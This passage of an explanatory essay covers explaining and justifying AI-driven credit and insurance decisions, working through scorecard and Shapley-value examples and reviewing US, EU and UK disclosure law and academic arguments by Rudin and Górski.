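# Explaining AI in Finance: Understanding the Model and Justifying the Individual Decision

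## Understanding a model and explaining a decision

Banks and insurers use statistical models and artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to lend to, what premium to charge and which payments look fraudulent. A typical model takes in facts about a customer and returns a number, such as a credit score or an estimated chance of default, and the firm acts on the number. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) lists credit scoring, the valuation of collateral and the pricing of insurance among the growing uses of AI.

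A loan applicant and a bank supervisor may want to know different things about the same lending model. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants to know what in her income, debts or payment record led to the refusal. The supervisor, a public official who examines the bank, wants to understand the model as a whole: what data it uses, what sort of borrower tends to score badly, how often the scores are wrong and in what conditions they would stop being useful.

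The supervisor wants model-level understanding, which is knowledge of how a system behaves in general, including its inputs, typical patterns, limits and error rates. Technical writers call this global explainability. The applicant is asking for a decision-level explanation (local explainability), an account of why the system gave this output in her case. Often she also wants to know whether the bank was right to refuse her. To answer that, the bank needs a justification, which shows that the decision is correct under the applicable rules and facts, whatever happened inside the model.

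### A scorecard, worked through

The plainest model in lending is the scorecard, a formula that adds or subtracts points for each fact about an applicant. Here is an invented one with three inputs:

Score = 600 + 2 × (income − 30) − 1.5 × (utilisation − 30) − 40 × missed payments

Income is in thousands, and utilisation is the percentage of her credit limits that the applicant has drawn. The lender approves anyone who scores 620 or more. The applicant earns 34 thousand, has drawn 50% of her limits and has missed one payment, so she scores 600 + 8 − 30 − 40 = 538, and the lender refuses her.

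To turn that score into reasons, the lender has to compare her with a reference applicant, who can be real or constructed. Suppose the reference applicant earns 40 thousand, has drawn 20% and has missed no payments. That applicant's score is 600 + 20 + 15 = 635, which is comfortably enough for approval and 97 points above hers.

| | Applicant | Reference applicant | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
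| Income (thousands) | 34 | 40 | 12 |
| Utilisation (%) | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Score | 538 | 635 | 97 |

The parts add up exactly to the gap because each input has its own term in the formula and no term depends on any other input. The explanation is also faithful, meaning that it describes what actually moved the output rather than just sounding plausible.

The division does depend on the reference applicant. Against one who earns 60 thousand, has drawn 40% of their available credit and has missed no payments (a score of 645), the gap of 107 points divides into 52 for income, 15 for utilisation and 40 for the missed payment. Income was the smallest reason before and is now the largest. Both divisions are exact and true to the formula, so even here a full answer to "why did you refuse me?" has to specify the applicant used for comparison.

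The supervisor can use the same formula to see that a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 40 points, which another 20 thousand of income would cancel. The income term also has no cap, so somebody who earns 200 thousand, has drawn 30% and has missed five payments scores 740 and gets the loan. An examiner who reads the formula can spot that in a minute and ask whether the bank intended it. The formula does not show how many borrowers with a score of 620 go on to default, which the bank learns by following its loans. But a scorecard is a directly readable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, and its single formula gives both the applicant and the supervisor much of what they need.

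A faithful explanation does not settle whether the decision was right. Suppose the credit bureau has mixed the applicant's file with that of a namesake, and the missed payment and the rise in her utilisation from 20% to 50% both come from the namesake's card. The explanation in the table is still faithful, because those figures did move the score. But on the correct facts she scores 600 + 8 + 15 = 623, and the lender should have approved her. If only the missed payment were an error, she would score 578, and the refusal would stand even though one of the reasons for it was false.

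A firm can also justify a decision without being able to explain why its model recommended it. For example, an insurer's model that nobody there understands might flag a claim for refusal, and a clerk might then find that the policy had lapsed a month before the accident. The lapse means the insurer doesn't owe the money, regardless of why the model flagged the claim.

Credit refusals are seldom this easy to check. The lender is acting on a prediction, and because it never makes the loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. It can show that its facts were correct, that it applied its own cut-off consistently, that the law permits the criteria it used, and that the model predicts well for similar applicants. The last of these requires an understanding of the model as a whole. Justifying a credit decision therefore depends more on general evidence about the model than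 justifying a claims decision does, and a list of reasons for the individual case cannot replace that evidence.

An explanation of a single decision may also miss unfairness between groups. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026) describes the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than comparable men although gender was not an explicit input. A faithful explanation of one woman's limit would have listed the inputs that produced it, so it would not have mentioned gender. Detecting a disparity between groups requires comparing many decisions.

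### Conflicting official definitions

Official documents do not agree on terms for these ideas, and some give the same term opposite meanings. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a body within the Bank for International Settlements that works on financial regulation and supervision. It uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how the model arrived at it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "explainability" for how and "interpretability" for why. *Managing explanations* acknowledges the conflict in a footnote. NIST is revising its framework, so its definitions may change.

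US banking agencies used their own definition of explainability. In 2021, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and four other agencies issued a joint consultation, *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling (2021), they defined explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The agencies added that a system may lack explainability in its overall functioning or in how it arrives at individual outcomes. Supervisors ask about the first, while applicants ask about the second.

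The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the five, supervises national banks and had a second definition in its examiners' handbook: the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes. The OCC withdrew that handbook in April 2026 with its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several more. The OECD asks that people affected by an outcome have easy-to-follow information that lets them understand how it came about. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss banking-law commentary on the FSI paper, uses "explainability" for both how the system works and why it produced a given result.

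What a bank has to do depends on the definition. It could satisfy the OCC's old wording, but not the OECD's, by training its own staff, even if its customers understood nothing. A bank could arguably meet a bare requirement to show how inputs produce outputs by handing over the model's code, but that would help hardly anyone.

The contrast between "how" and "why" also does not match the contrast between the model and the decision. One of the FSI paper's examples of a "how" question is about the refusal to insure one particular property. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also have no separate term for justification. They describe explaining a complex model as a task that takes "reasoning and justification for why the model made certain decisions", which combines what caused the model's output with what would make the decision right. The merged credit file shows why it is useful to separate the two.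 When an official asks for "explainability", it is useful to find out whether the request concerns the whole model or one output, and who has to understand the answer.

### Who needs which kind

Roughly speaking, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue, understanding the model matters more to developers, validators and regulators, while explaining a decision matters more to individual customers, for instance in credit decisions. To find mistakes in the model, a developer needs to know which variables it relies on. Validators, who are colleagues independent of the developers, test whether the model suits its purpose and want to know where it fails. Supervisors want to judge whether the bank has the model under control. A customer wants to know what to dispute, or what to change before applying again.

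The division is not strict. A supervisor investigating a complaint needs an explanation of that one case, as does a loan officer who has to tell the customer the outcome or decide whether to override the score. A customer who suspects discrimination is asking about the model, since her own file cannot show how the bank treats other people.

The form of the answer has to vary too. *Managing explanations* cites an argument from cognitive load research that people can take in only about seven rules at a time, so a complete account of a complex model may be accurate and still useless to the person who receives it. The paper also reports that the Canadian supervisor OSFI and the Global Risk Institute would set the required level of explanation according to what needs explaining, the audience, how much is at stake and how complex the model is. *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, a UK Financial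 Conduct Authority (FCA) paper by FCA and Bank of England staff, argues for "sufficient interpretability", a balance between the benefits of machine learning and the need to make sense of its results, and expects the right balance to depend on the use and on who is asking. *Audience-Dependent Explanations for AI-Based Risk Management Tools*, a survey by researchers in Winterthur, goes further and calls the matter "entirely audience-dependent". That seems too strong. How to present an explanation depends on the audience, but whether it is faithful does not, since a claim that a missed payment lowered a score by 40 points is equally true or false for every reader.

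Banks do most of their work on model-level understanding as part of model risk management, their procedures for building, testing, approving, monitoring and retiring models. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three US agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, and note that even a sound model carries high risk if people misuse it. Under the guidance, a bank keeps an inventory of its models. Validators examine whether a model's design makes sense and compare its outputs with actual outcomes, generally before first use. Staff then watch for deterioration as products, clients or markets change. Throughout, people with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change are meant to question the model, which the agencies call "effective challenge". The effort grows with the model's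 complexity and its importance to the business. Very little of this work concerns any individual customer's case. The guidance replaced a 2011 text and is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may do so if the bank breaks the law or engages in unsafe practice.

### From scorecards to language models

The scorecard could serve both the applicant and the supervisor because its inputs never interact. A small change would prevent this. Suppose a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points when utilisation is 30% or less, but by 80 points when utilisation is higher, on the theory that it is a worse sign in somebody who is already stretched. The applicant now scores 600 + 8 − 30 − 80 = 498. The original reference applicant still scores 635, so the gap is 137 points. Income accounts for 12 of them as before, which leaves 125 to divide between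 utilisation and the missed payment.

There are two ways to do it. Starting from the reference applicant, we can raise utilisation first, which takes off 45 points, and then add the missed payment, which takes off another 80. Or we can add the missed payment first, which takes off 40 points, and then raise utilisation, which takes off another 85. Both orders add up to 125, but whichever change comes second looks like the bigger reason. Each change takes off 40 more points when it comes second, and those 40 points come from the combination rather than from either input alone. After-the-fact methods, which explain a finished model from outside by probing its inputs and outputs, have to divide such points between the inputs by convention. SHAP, the best known of these methods, uses a rule from game theory.

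The general statement about the model has changed as well. If a quarter of all applicants have utilisation above 30%, a missed payment lowers the score by 50 points on average. The bank could truthfully report that figure to its supervisor, but it would be wrong for every applicant, because each loses either 40 or 80 points.

Boosted trees contain many interactions of this sort. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is utilisation above 45%? has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?) that ends in a number. A person can follow one small tree as easily as a scorecard. Boosting builds trees one after another, fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and adds up all their numbers. With several hundred trees, the applicant's score is the sum of several hundred such numbers. An engineer can print every path that her data took, but utilisation may appear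 in most of those paths alongside other inputs, so the printout is of little use to her as a reason. With 20 inputs, there are about 2.4 billion billion orders in which to move from the reference applicant to her, and each may divide the gap between their scores differently among the inputs.

So the bank can test such a model thoroughly, know how well it ranks borrowers and where it goes wrong, and still be unable to give the applicant a short, exact explanation. Researchers responded by studying how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, without examining its inner workings. For example, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, changed the inputs to a machine-learning model of mortgage default and measured how much each one influenced the output.

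A neural network is even further from readable rules. It passes the inputs through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them, applies a non-linear function and sends the result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network may have more of them than training examples. A path through a tree consists of questions about the applicant, but a weight in a middle layer usually corresponds to nothing a loan officer would recognise. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs. An analyst can measure how the output responds when one input changes, but there is no single correct way to divide the result among inputs that act together.

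Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, make individual decisions harder to explain. They have billions of parameters (GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion). Their input need not be a fixed list of factors. A model may receive an entire loan file as text, and any phrase in it might affect the output. The model then produces text one piece at a time, drawing at random among the likelier continuations, so the same file can yield different answers on different runs. Chance may therefore be part of the true explanation for an output. A bank can ask the model for its reasons and will get a fluent answer, but the FSI paper warns that an appealing explanation need not match the process that produced the output.

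The bank has usually not built the language model either. It licenses one from a technology company and may never learn what data it was trained on, which weakens the bank's model-level understanding too. The problem also affects other kinds of AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

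US supervisors now handle these systems separately. The April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions. At the end of 2024, Crisanto and colleagues found that generative AI was still relatively rare in customer-facing and high-risk work. By November 2026, the OCC (2026) had issued its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, under the US government's new term "Super Intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. Explainability is one of nine factors that a bank may weigh when it rates the risk of a use, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC acknowledges that the complexity and opacity of these systems may make an outcome harder to explain, but it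 does not change banks' underlying legal obligations.

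## The view that every decision must come with its own reasons

One of the duties the OCC left in place dates from 1976, when Congress began requiring American lenders to give reasons for their refusals. The duty rests on the view that a firm should not decide a person's case by machine if it cannot tell her why it refused her.

A Senate report on the 1976 law explained why lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, drew on the report in a circular in the Federal Register (2022). A refused applicant who knows the reasons can work to improve her credit standing. If the lender acted on "misinformation or inadequate information", she can have the mistake corrected. A lender that knows it will have to explain its decision also finds it harder to discriminate.

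The strongest of these arguments is probably that reasons let applicants correct errors, since often nobody else can. In the merged credit file, the namesake's missed payment looks like any other in the bank's database, and the validators have no outcome to check because the bank never made the loan. But the applicant knows at once that she never held that card. A letter that names the missed payment gives her something to dispute, unlike one that reports only a low score. Suppose a lender refuses 50,000 people a year, 1% of them because of somebody else's debts. If the lender measures its error rate on the loans it made, the figure leaves out those 500 people.

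On this view, a bank cannot substitute general evidence about its model for the reasons behind a decision. Even if the model is right about 95% of applicants, neither the bank nor an individual applicant can tell from that figure whether she is among the other 5%.

Reasons also help people improve their prospects, but only if the reasons concern something they can change. An applicant who learns that her card balances lowered her score by 45 points can pay them down. She cannot change her age, though she may have grounds for a complaint if she learns that it counted against her.

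The argument about discrimination is weaker. As the Apple Card case showed, a list of the inputs behind one woman's credit limit cannot show how the lender treats men. A duty to name factors may still deter a lender from using ones it would be embarrassed to name. An investigator can also look for patterns across thousands of notices, but that is a general study of the model.

### The United States

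The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Under the Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must give the customer an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the reasons or offer to supply them. The lender's reasons have to be specific, and they have to include the principal ones behind its decision. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policy or a failure to reach the passing score.

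The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so in effect the explanation must be faithful. The lender must include a principal reason even if it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against him, the notice has to include it.

The rule does not require a very informative explanation. The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The duty covers only the individual decision, so the applicant learns nothing about how the model works in general. The lender names the factors but not their weights, so it reveals little of its formula. The CFPB's comments contain no exception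 for trade secrets.

The comments also accept more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. These are two different reference applicants, and they can produce different notices. The scorecard applicant has 8 points for income, −30 for utilisation and −40 for her missed payment. Here are some invented averages:

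| | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 30 | 22 | 50 | 42 |
| Utilisation | −30 | −6 | 24 | −12 | 18 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −2 | 38 | −16 | 24 |

The total shortfall is 84 points under both methods, but a lender that gives two reasons would name the missed payment and utilisation under one, and income and the missed payment under the other. Both notices are lawful and true to the formula. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) favour a reference close to the pass mark because the applicant wants to know why she fell short of approval, and that seems right.

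Interactions between inputs cause more trouble. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-family method assigns 2 of the 4 units to each interacting input, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure is a bureau's mistake, correcting it would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor would, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

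Ranking factors by how much changing each one alone would affect the result does not solve the problem. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking gives no weight to either. The lender might do better to name the combination as one reason, and nothing in the comments seems to prevent this.

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use an algorithm whose complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. It added in a footnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with a less readable model.

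Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not choose the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms if the true reason is not listed. If a model rejected an applicant because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. Nor would "purchasing history" if the lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop she used.

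The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" but does not intend to rely on the guidance in the meantime. The circulars themselves never bound lenders, and the regulation and comments they quoted remain. A lender with an opaque model must therefore still give accurate reasons, but the bureau no longer says it will object to the model.

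Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a CFPB rule effective July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, regardless of the lender's intent. State law may still cover such cases. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender that arose partly from AI models with possible disparate harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Federal cases under the regulation will presumably depend more on how a lender treated particular people, which would make honest individual reasons more valuable as evidence.

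ECOA covers only lenders, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice from anyone, including an insurer, who takes adverse action based on a consumer report. If the firm used a credit score, it must disclose the score and, generally, up to four key factors that lowered it. Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account and offer a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). That would help the applicant with the merged file even if the bank ranked its reasons badly.

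### The European Union

In European data protection law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the customer explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, the customer can demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

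Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could refer to the system in general or to one decision. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and creates no rights by itself. National courts tended to read the duty narrowly. According to Górski (2026), *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, an Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights of the factors, and an Austrian court ruled similarly.

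The CJEU first had to settle who owes the information. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also pointed out that the lender had made the decision. The German court saw a gap because the lender made the decision but only SCHUFA understood the score.

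The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the bureau as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The ruling seems not to cover cases where the lender gives the score only modest weight, and a refused customer may find it hard to learn how much weight the lender gave it.

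The Court considered what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce its decision, even though the company had supplied nothing further. The court that heard CK's next challenge also suspected that the information was untrue, because the company had given her a score that indicated good creditworthiness.

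That court's expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU decided that Article 15 required the company to explain the "procedure and principles" so that CK could understand which of her data it had used, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step would be enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to "understand and challenge" the decision. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might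 be enough, meaning a statement of how far a change in a person's data would have led to a different result.

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) quotes the Court's full phrase, "the procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" has the same effect here as in the American comments. It rules out an explanation that is merely a plausible account of how a sensible lender might have scored CK.

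Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) that, under the ruling, a company making this claim must disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much of it, if any, the customer may see. The Court also ruled out the Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

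Two newer laws add to these rights. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a lender's assessment when it involves automated processing, including the "logic and risks" of the processing and its effects on the decision. This applies even if the assessment is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having a clerk approve each score.

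Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for consumer credit scoring. The person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". But the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides the right. That conclusion may be too broad, since the directive excludes mortgages, for instance, and the GDPR right applies only to decisions that are automated in the Article 22 sense. If a loan officer uses a score in refusing a mortgage, the applicant might therefore still need Article 86.

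### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Firms may take such decisions on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, a firm must give the customer information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

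The new articles do not expressly entitle her to the reasons, but a court might read the duty to inform as including them, because a refusal would be hard to contest without them. She also keeps the right to information about the logic involved. But the two CJEU rulings came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider them without having to follow them.

| Rule | General account | Individual account | Trade secrets |
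|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | No | Yes, the principal reasons | No exception in the comments |
| EU: GDPR Article 15 | Yes, in outline | Yes | A court or authority weighs them case by case |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, logic and risks | Yes, effects on the decision | No special rule in Article 18(8) |
| EU: AI Act Article 86 | The system's role in the procedure | Yes, the main elements | Open to limits in other EU or national law |
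| UK: amended data protection law | Yes, on request | Information about the decision, with no express duty to give reasons | General balance between access and others' rights |

### Rudin's argument for readable models

None of these laws prescribes a type of model, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the law should. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a directly readable model performs equally well. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for people to follow.

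The core argument is that an after-the-fact explanation is in effect a second, simpler model of the original. If it matched the original in every case, the firm could use the simpler model instead. So it must differ in some cases, and in those cases the explanation is false. For example, if a simple approximation agrees with a lender's model on 95% of refusals and the lender refuses 20,000 people a year, 1,000 of them get reasons from a model that would have approved them.

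Even when the two models agree on the result, they may use different inputs to reach it. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula in which race mattered, and inferred that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend on age in a way the formula could not represent. If so, race may have mattered in the formula only because the approximation was poor.

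Secret formulas also make data errors hard to detect. Somebody has to enter the facts that COMPAS uses, which can number more than a hundred per person, and a defendant who can't see the formula can hardly tell whether a typing error changed the result. With a scorecard, the applicant can redo the sum. Rudin answers the objection that customers would game a published formula by arguing that a well-designed score rewards conduct that reduces risk. For example, a customer who pays off debts to raise a credit score also becomes a better borrower.

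Rudin's logical argument is strong against an explanation that is a simplified copy of the whole model. It is weaker against a statement about a single decision, which can be true without copying the model. For example, a lender can test the claim "With utilisation at 30% you would have been approved" by running the model again, and the claim can be exactly right even if nobody understands the rest of the model. The argument therefore shows that a firm using a black box must check each explanation separately, but not that every explanation is false. With a scorecard, the firm can take the explanation directly from the formula.

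Readable models solve only part of the problem, because a scorecard's reasons still depend on the reference applicant and on how the lender divides any interactions. Someone reading the formula can at least see an interaction and report it. Górski adds that people need some training to follow even simple models. How much accuracy a lender gives up has to be measured, and Rudin's main proposal applies only where no accuracy is lost. A weaker version would require firms that introduce a black box to report how well readable alternatives perform.

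The CFPB's 2022 circular was narrower than either version. The agency objected only to models for which the lender could not give accurate reasons, so a lender able to verify its explanations could have kept using a black-box model.

### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Górski, a researcher in Warsaw who also builds explanation software, criticizes the demand for explanations on different grounds. Lawyers who tried the output of methods such as SHAP were unsure what to make of it, and Górski thinks consumers would understand it no better. Developers designed these tools to find faults in models. Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a bank complies with the law on paper by passing the results on to a customer without helping her understand the decision.

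On this argument, she should get a justification that sets out the facts of her case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and the reasoning that leads from these to the decision. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the grounds that support it. The parties to a court case want reasons that stand up in law, not a record of the judge's brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert has decided, and Górski argues that a bank likewise should not be able to give a score in place of reasons.

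Much of this is persuasive. The merged credit file showed that a decision can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful, and a customer who wants to overturn a refusal needs to know which rule the bank applied to her. The paper is less clear about whether justification should replace explanation or accompany it. The abstract calls for both, but a later passage favours an approach that leaves the model's inner workings "black-boxed" and describes how the score fits into the bank's procedure.

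The comparison with judges fails if justification is meant to replace explanation. A judge who finds the reasons for a ruling unsound can change the ruling, and higher courts can review those reasons. A clerk who writes a justification for a model's refusal may be unable to change the decision. If the clerk would have defended the refusal whatever the file contained, the letter is a rationalisation, even if every statement in it is true.

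This need not happen with the claim on a lapsed insurance policy, since a clerk who found the policy in force would have to pay. Górski cites a similar American case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court accepted the use of a secret COMPAS score in sentencing because the judge had separate grounds for the sentence. However, a judge who has seen the score may not be able to decide independently of it.

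Credit is harder, since no rule determines who must get a loan and almost every applicant has some weaknesses. If a refused applicant is worse than average on eight of a model's twenty inputs, a clerk asked for four reasons could choose them in 70 ways, and every set would be true and relevant. But at most a few of those sets would reflect the inputs that led the model to refuse the loan.

A bank can expose a rationalisation by applying the stated reasons to other applicants. If it attributes a refusal to high utilisation and a missed payment, it can count the applicants it approved whose records were as bad or worse on both. If there are many, those facts do not explain the refusal. The bank can do this without examining the model's internal workings, so Górski's approach could include it. However, a justification that passes this test may still omit a factor that mattered.

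American law already requires the reasons to come from whatever determined the decision. Under the CFPB's comments, if an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes and a loan officer then refuses her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after further review, they must come from both. A loan officer would therefore break the rule by substituting his own justification, however sensible, for a refusal the score had already settled. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" supports the same approach, though Górski does not discuss that ruling.

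Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to constrain them. But Górski concedes that these models invent facts and that the results may be only "seemingly convincing". The larger risk is that a bank could use such a system to make any refusal look well founded. The system would be safer if it could report that it had found no adequate grounds for a decision and the bank then had to reconsider it.

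A sound justification can hide something that an explanation would reveal. Suppose the insurer's model flags claims mainly from certain neighbourhoods. Clerks check each flagged claim and refuse only those where the policy had lapsed, so they can justify every refusal. Elsewhere the insurer pays claims on lapsed policies because nobody checks them. The refused customers have no grounds for complaint under their contracts, and their refusal letters are accurate. Only someone who asked why the model had flagged their claims would find that the insurer was enforcing its rules in some neighbourhoods and not others.

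## The view that reasons can be worked out after the fact

Many lenders and their software vendors think a firm can find out why a model refused an applicant without making the model simpler. They would use whichever model predicts best, then derive the reasons for each refusal from how its score changes when the inputs change.

Zest AI, which sells machine-learning credit models to lenders, argues in *Model Explainability* (2025) that lenders have long worked out reasons after the fact. Even a simple underwriting model has a few dozen inputs, so a computer works out the reasons from the finished model. Reading the formula wouldn't be enough, because an input with a large weight hardly affects who gets a loan if nearly every applicant has the same value. Zest AI also argues that a less accurate model does harm, because the lender refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more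 who can't.

The scorecard supports part of this view, since even with a scorecard the lender had to subtract one set of points from another to get its reasons. But subtraction is not enough when inputs interact.

Some early attempts to work out reasons after the fact failed. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), guidance that the nonprofit FinRegLab drew up with large American banks, describes companies that built a second, simpler model to imitate their underwriting model and took their reasons from the imitation. FinRegLab now advises against using such imitations for adverse action notices, accepting Rudin's objection to them. Most lenders with complex models now prefer methods that run the actual model on altered versions of the applicant's record.

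### Shapley values

The game theory behind SHAP dates from the early 1950s, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how players who earn a sum together should divide it. When SHAP is applied to lending, the players are the model's inputs, and the sum is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference applicant.

Suppose the reference applicant scores 650 and the lender approves anyone who reaches 600. Someone who differs from the reference only in having high utilisation would score 640, as would someone who differs only in having a short credit history. The applicant has both and scores 560, so the lender refuses her. Each factor alone accounts for only 10 of the 90 points between her and the reference, and the other 70 come from the combination.

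To divide the gap, the lender starts with the reference applicant's inputs and changes them to the actual applicant's values one at a time, recording how far the score moves at each step. It repeats this for every order and averages each input's effect. If utilisation changes first, it takes off 10 points and the short history then takes off 80. In the other order, the short history takes off 10 and utilisation takes off 80. Each factor's average is −45, and the two add up to the gap of −90.

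For a model with any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ (phi) is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of other inputs that have already switched to the applicant's values, and |S| is how many it contains. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty set. v(S) is the model's score for a composite record with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference applicant's values for all the others. v(S ∪ {i}) is the score once input i has switched too. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1 (3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1). The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

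For utilisation in the example, S is either empty or contains only the short history, and each case has a weight of one half. The share is ½ × (640 − 650) + ½ × (560 − 640) = −45.

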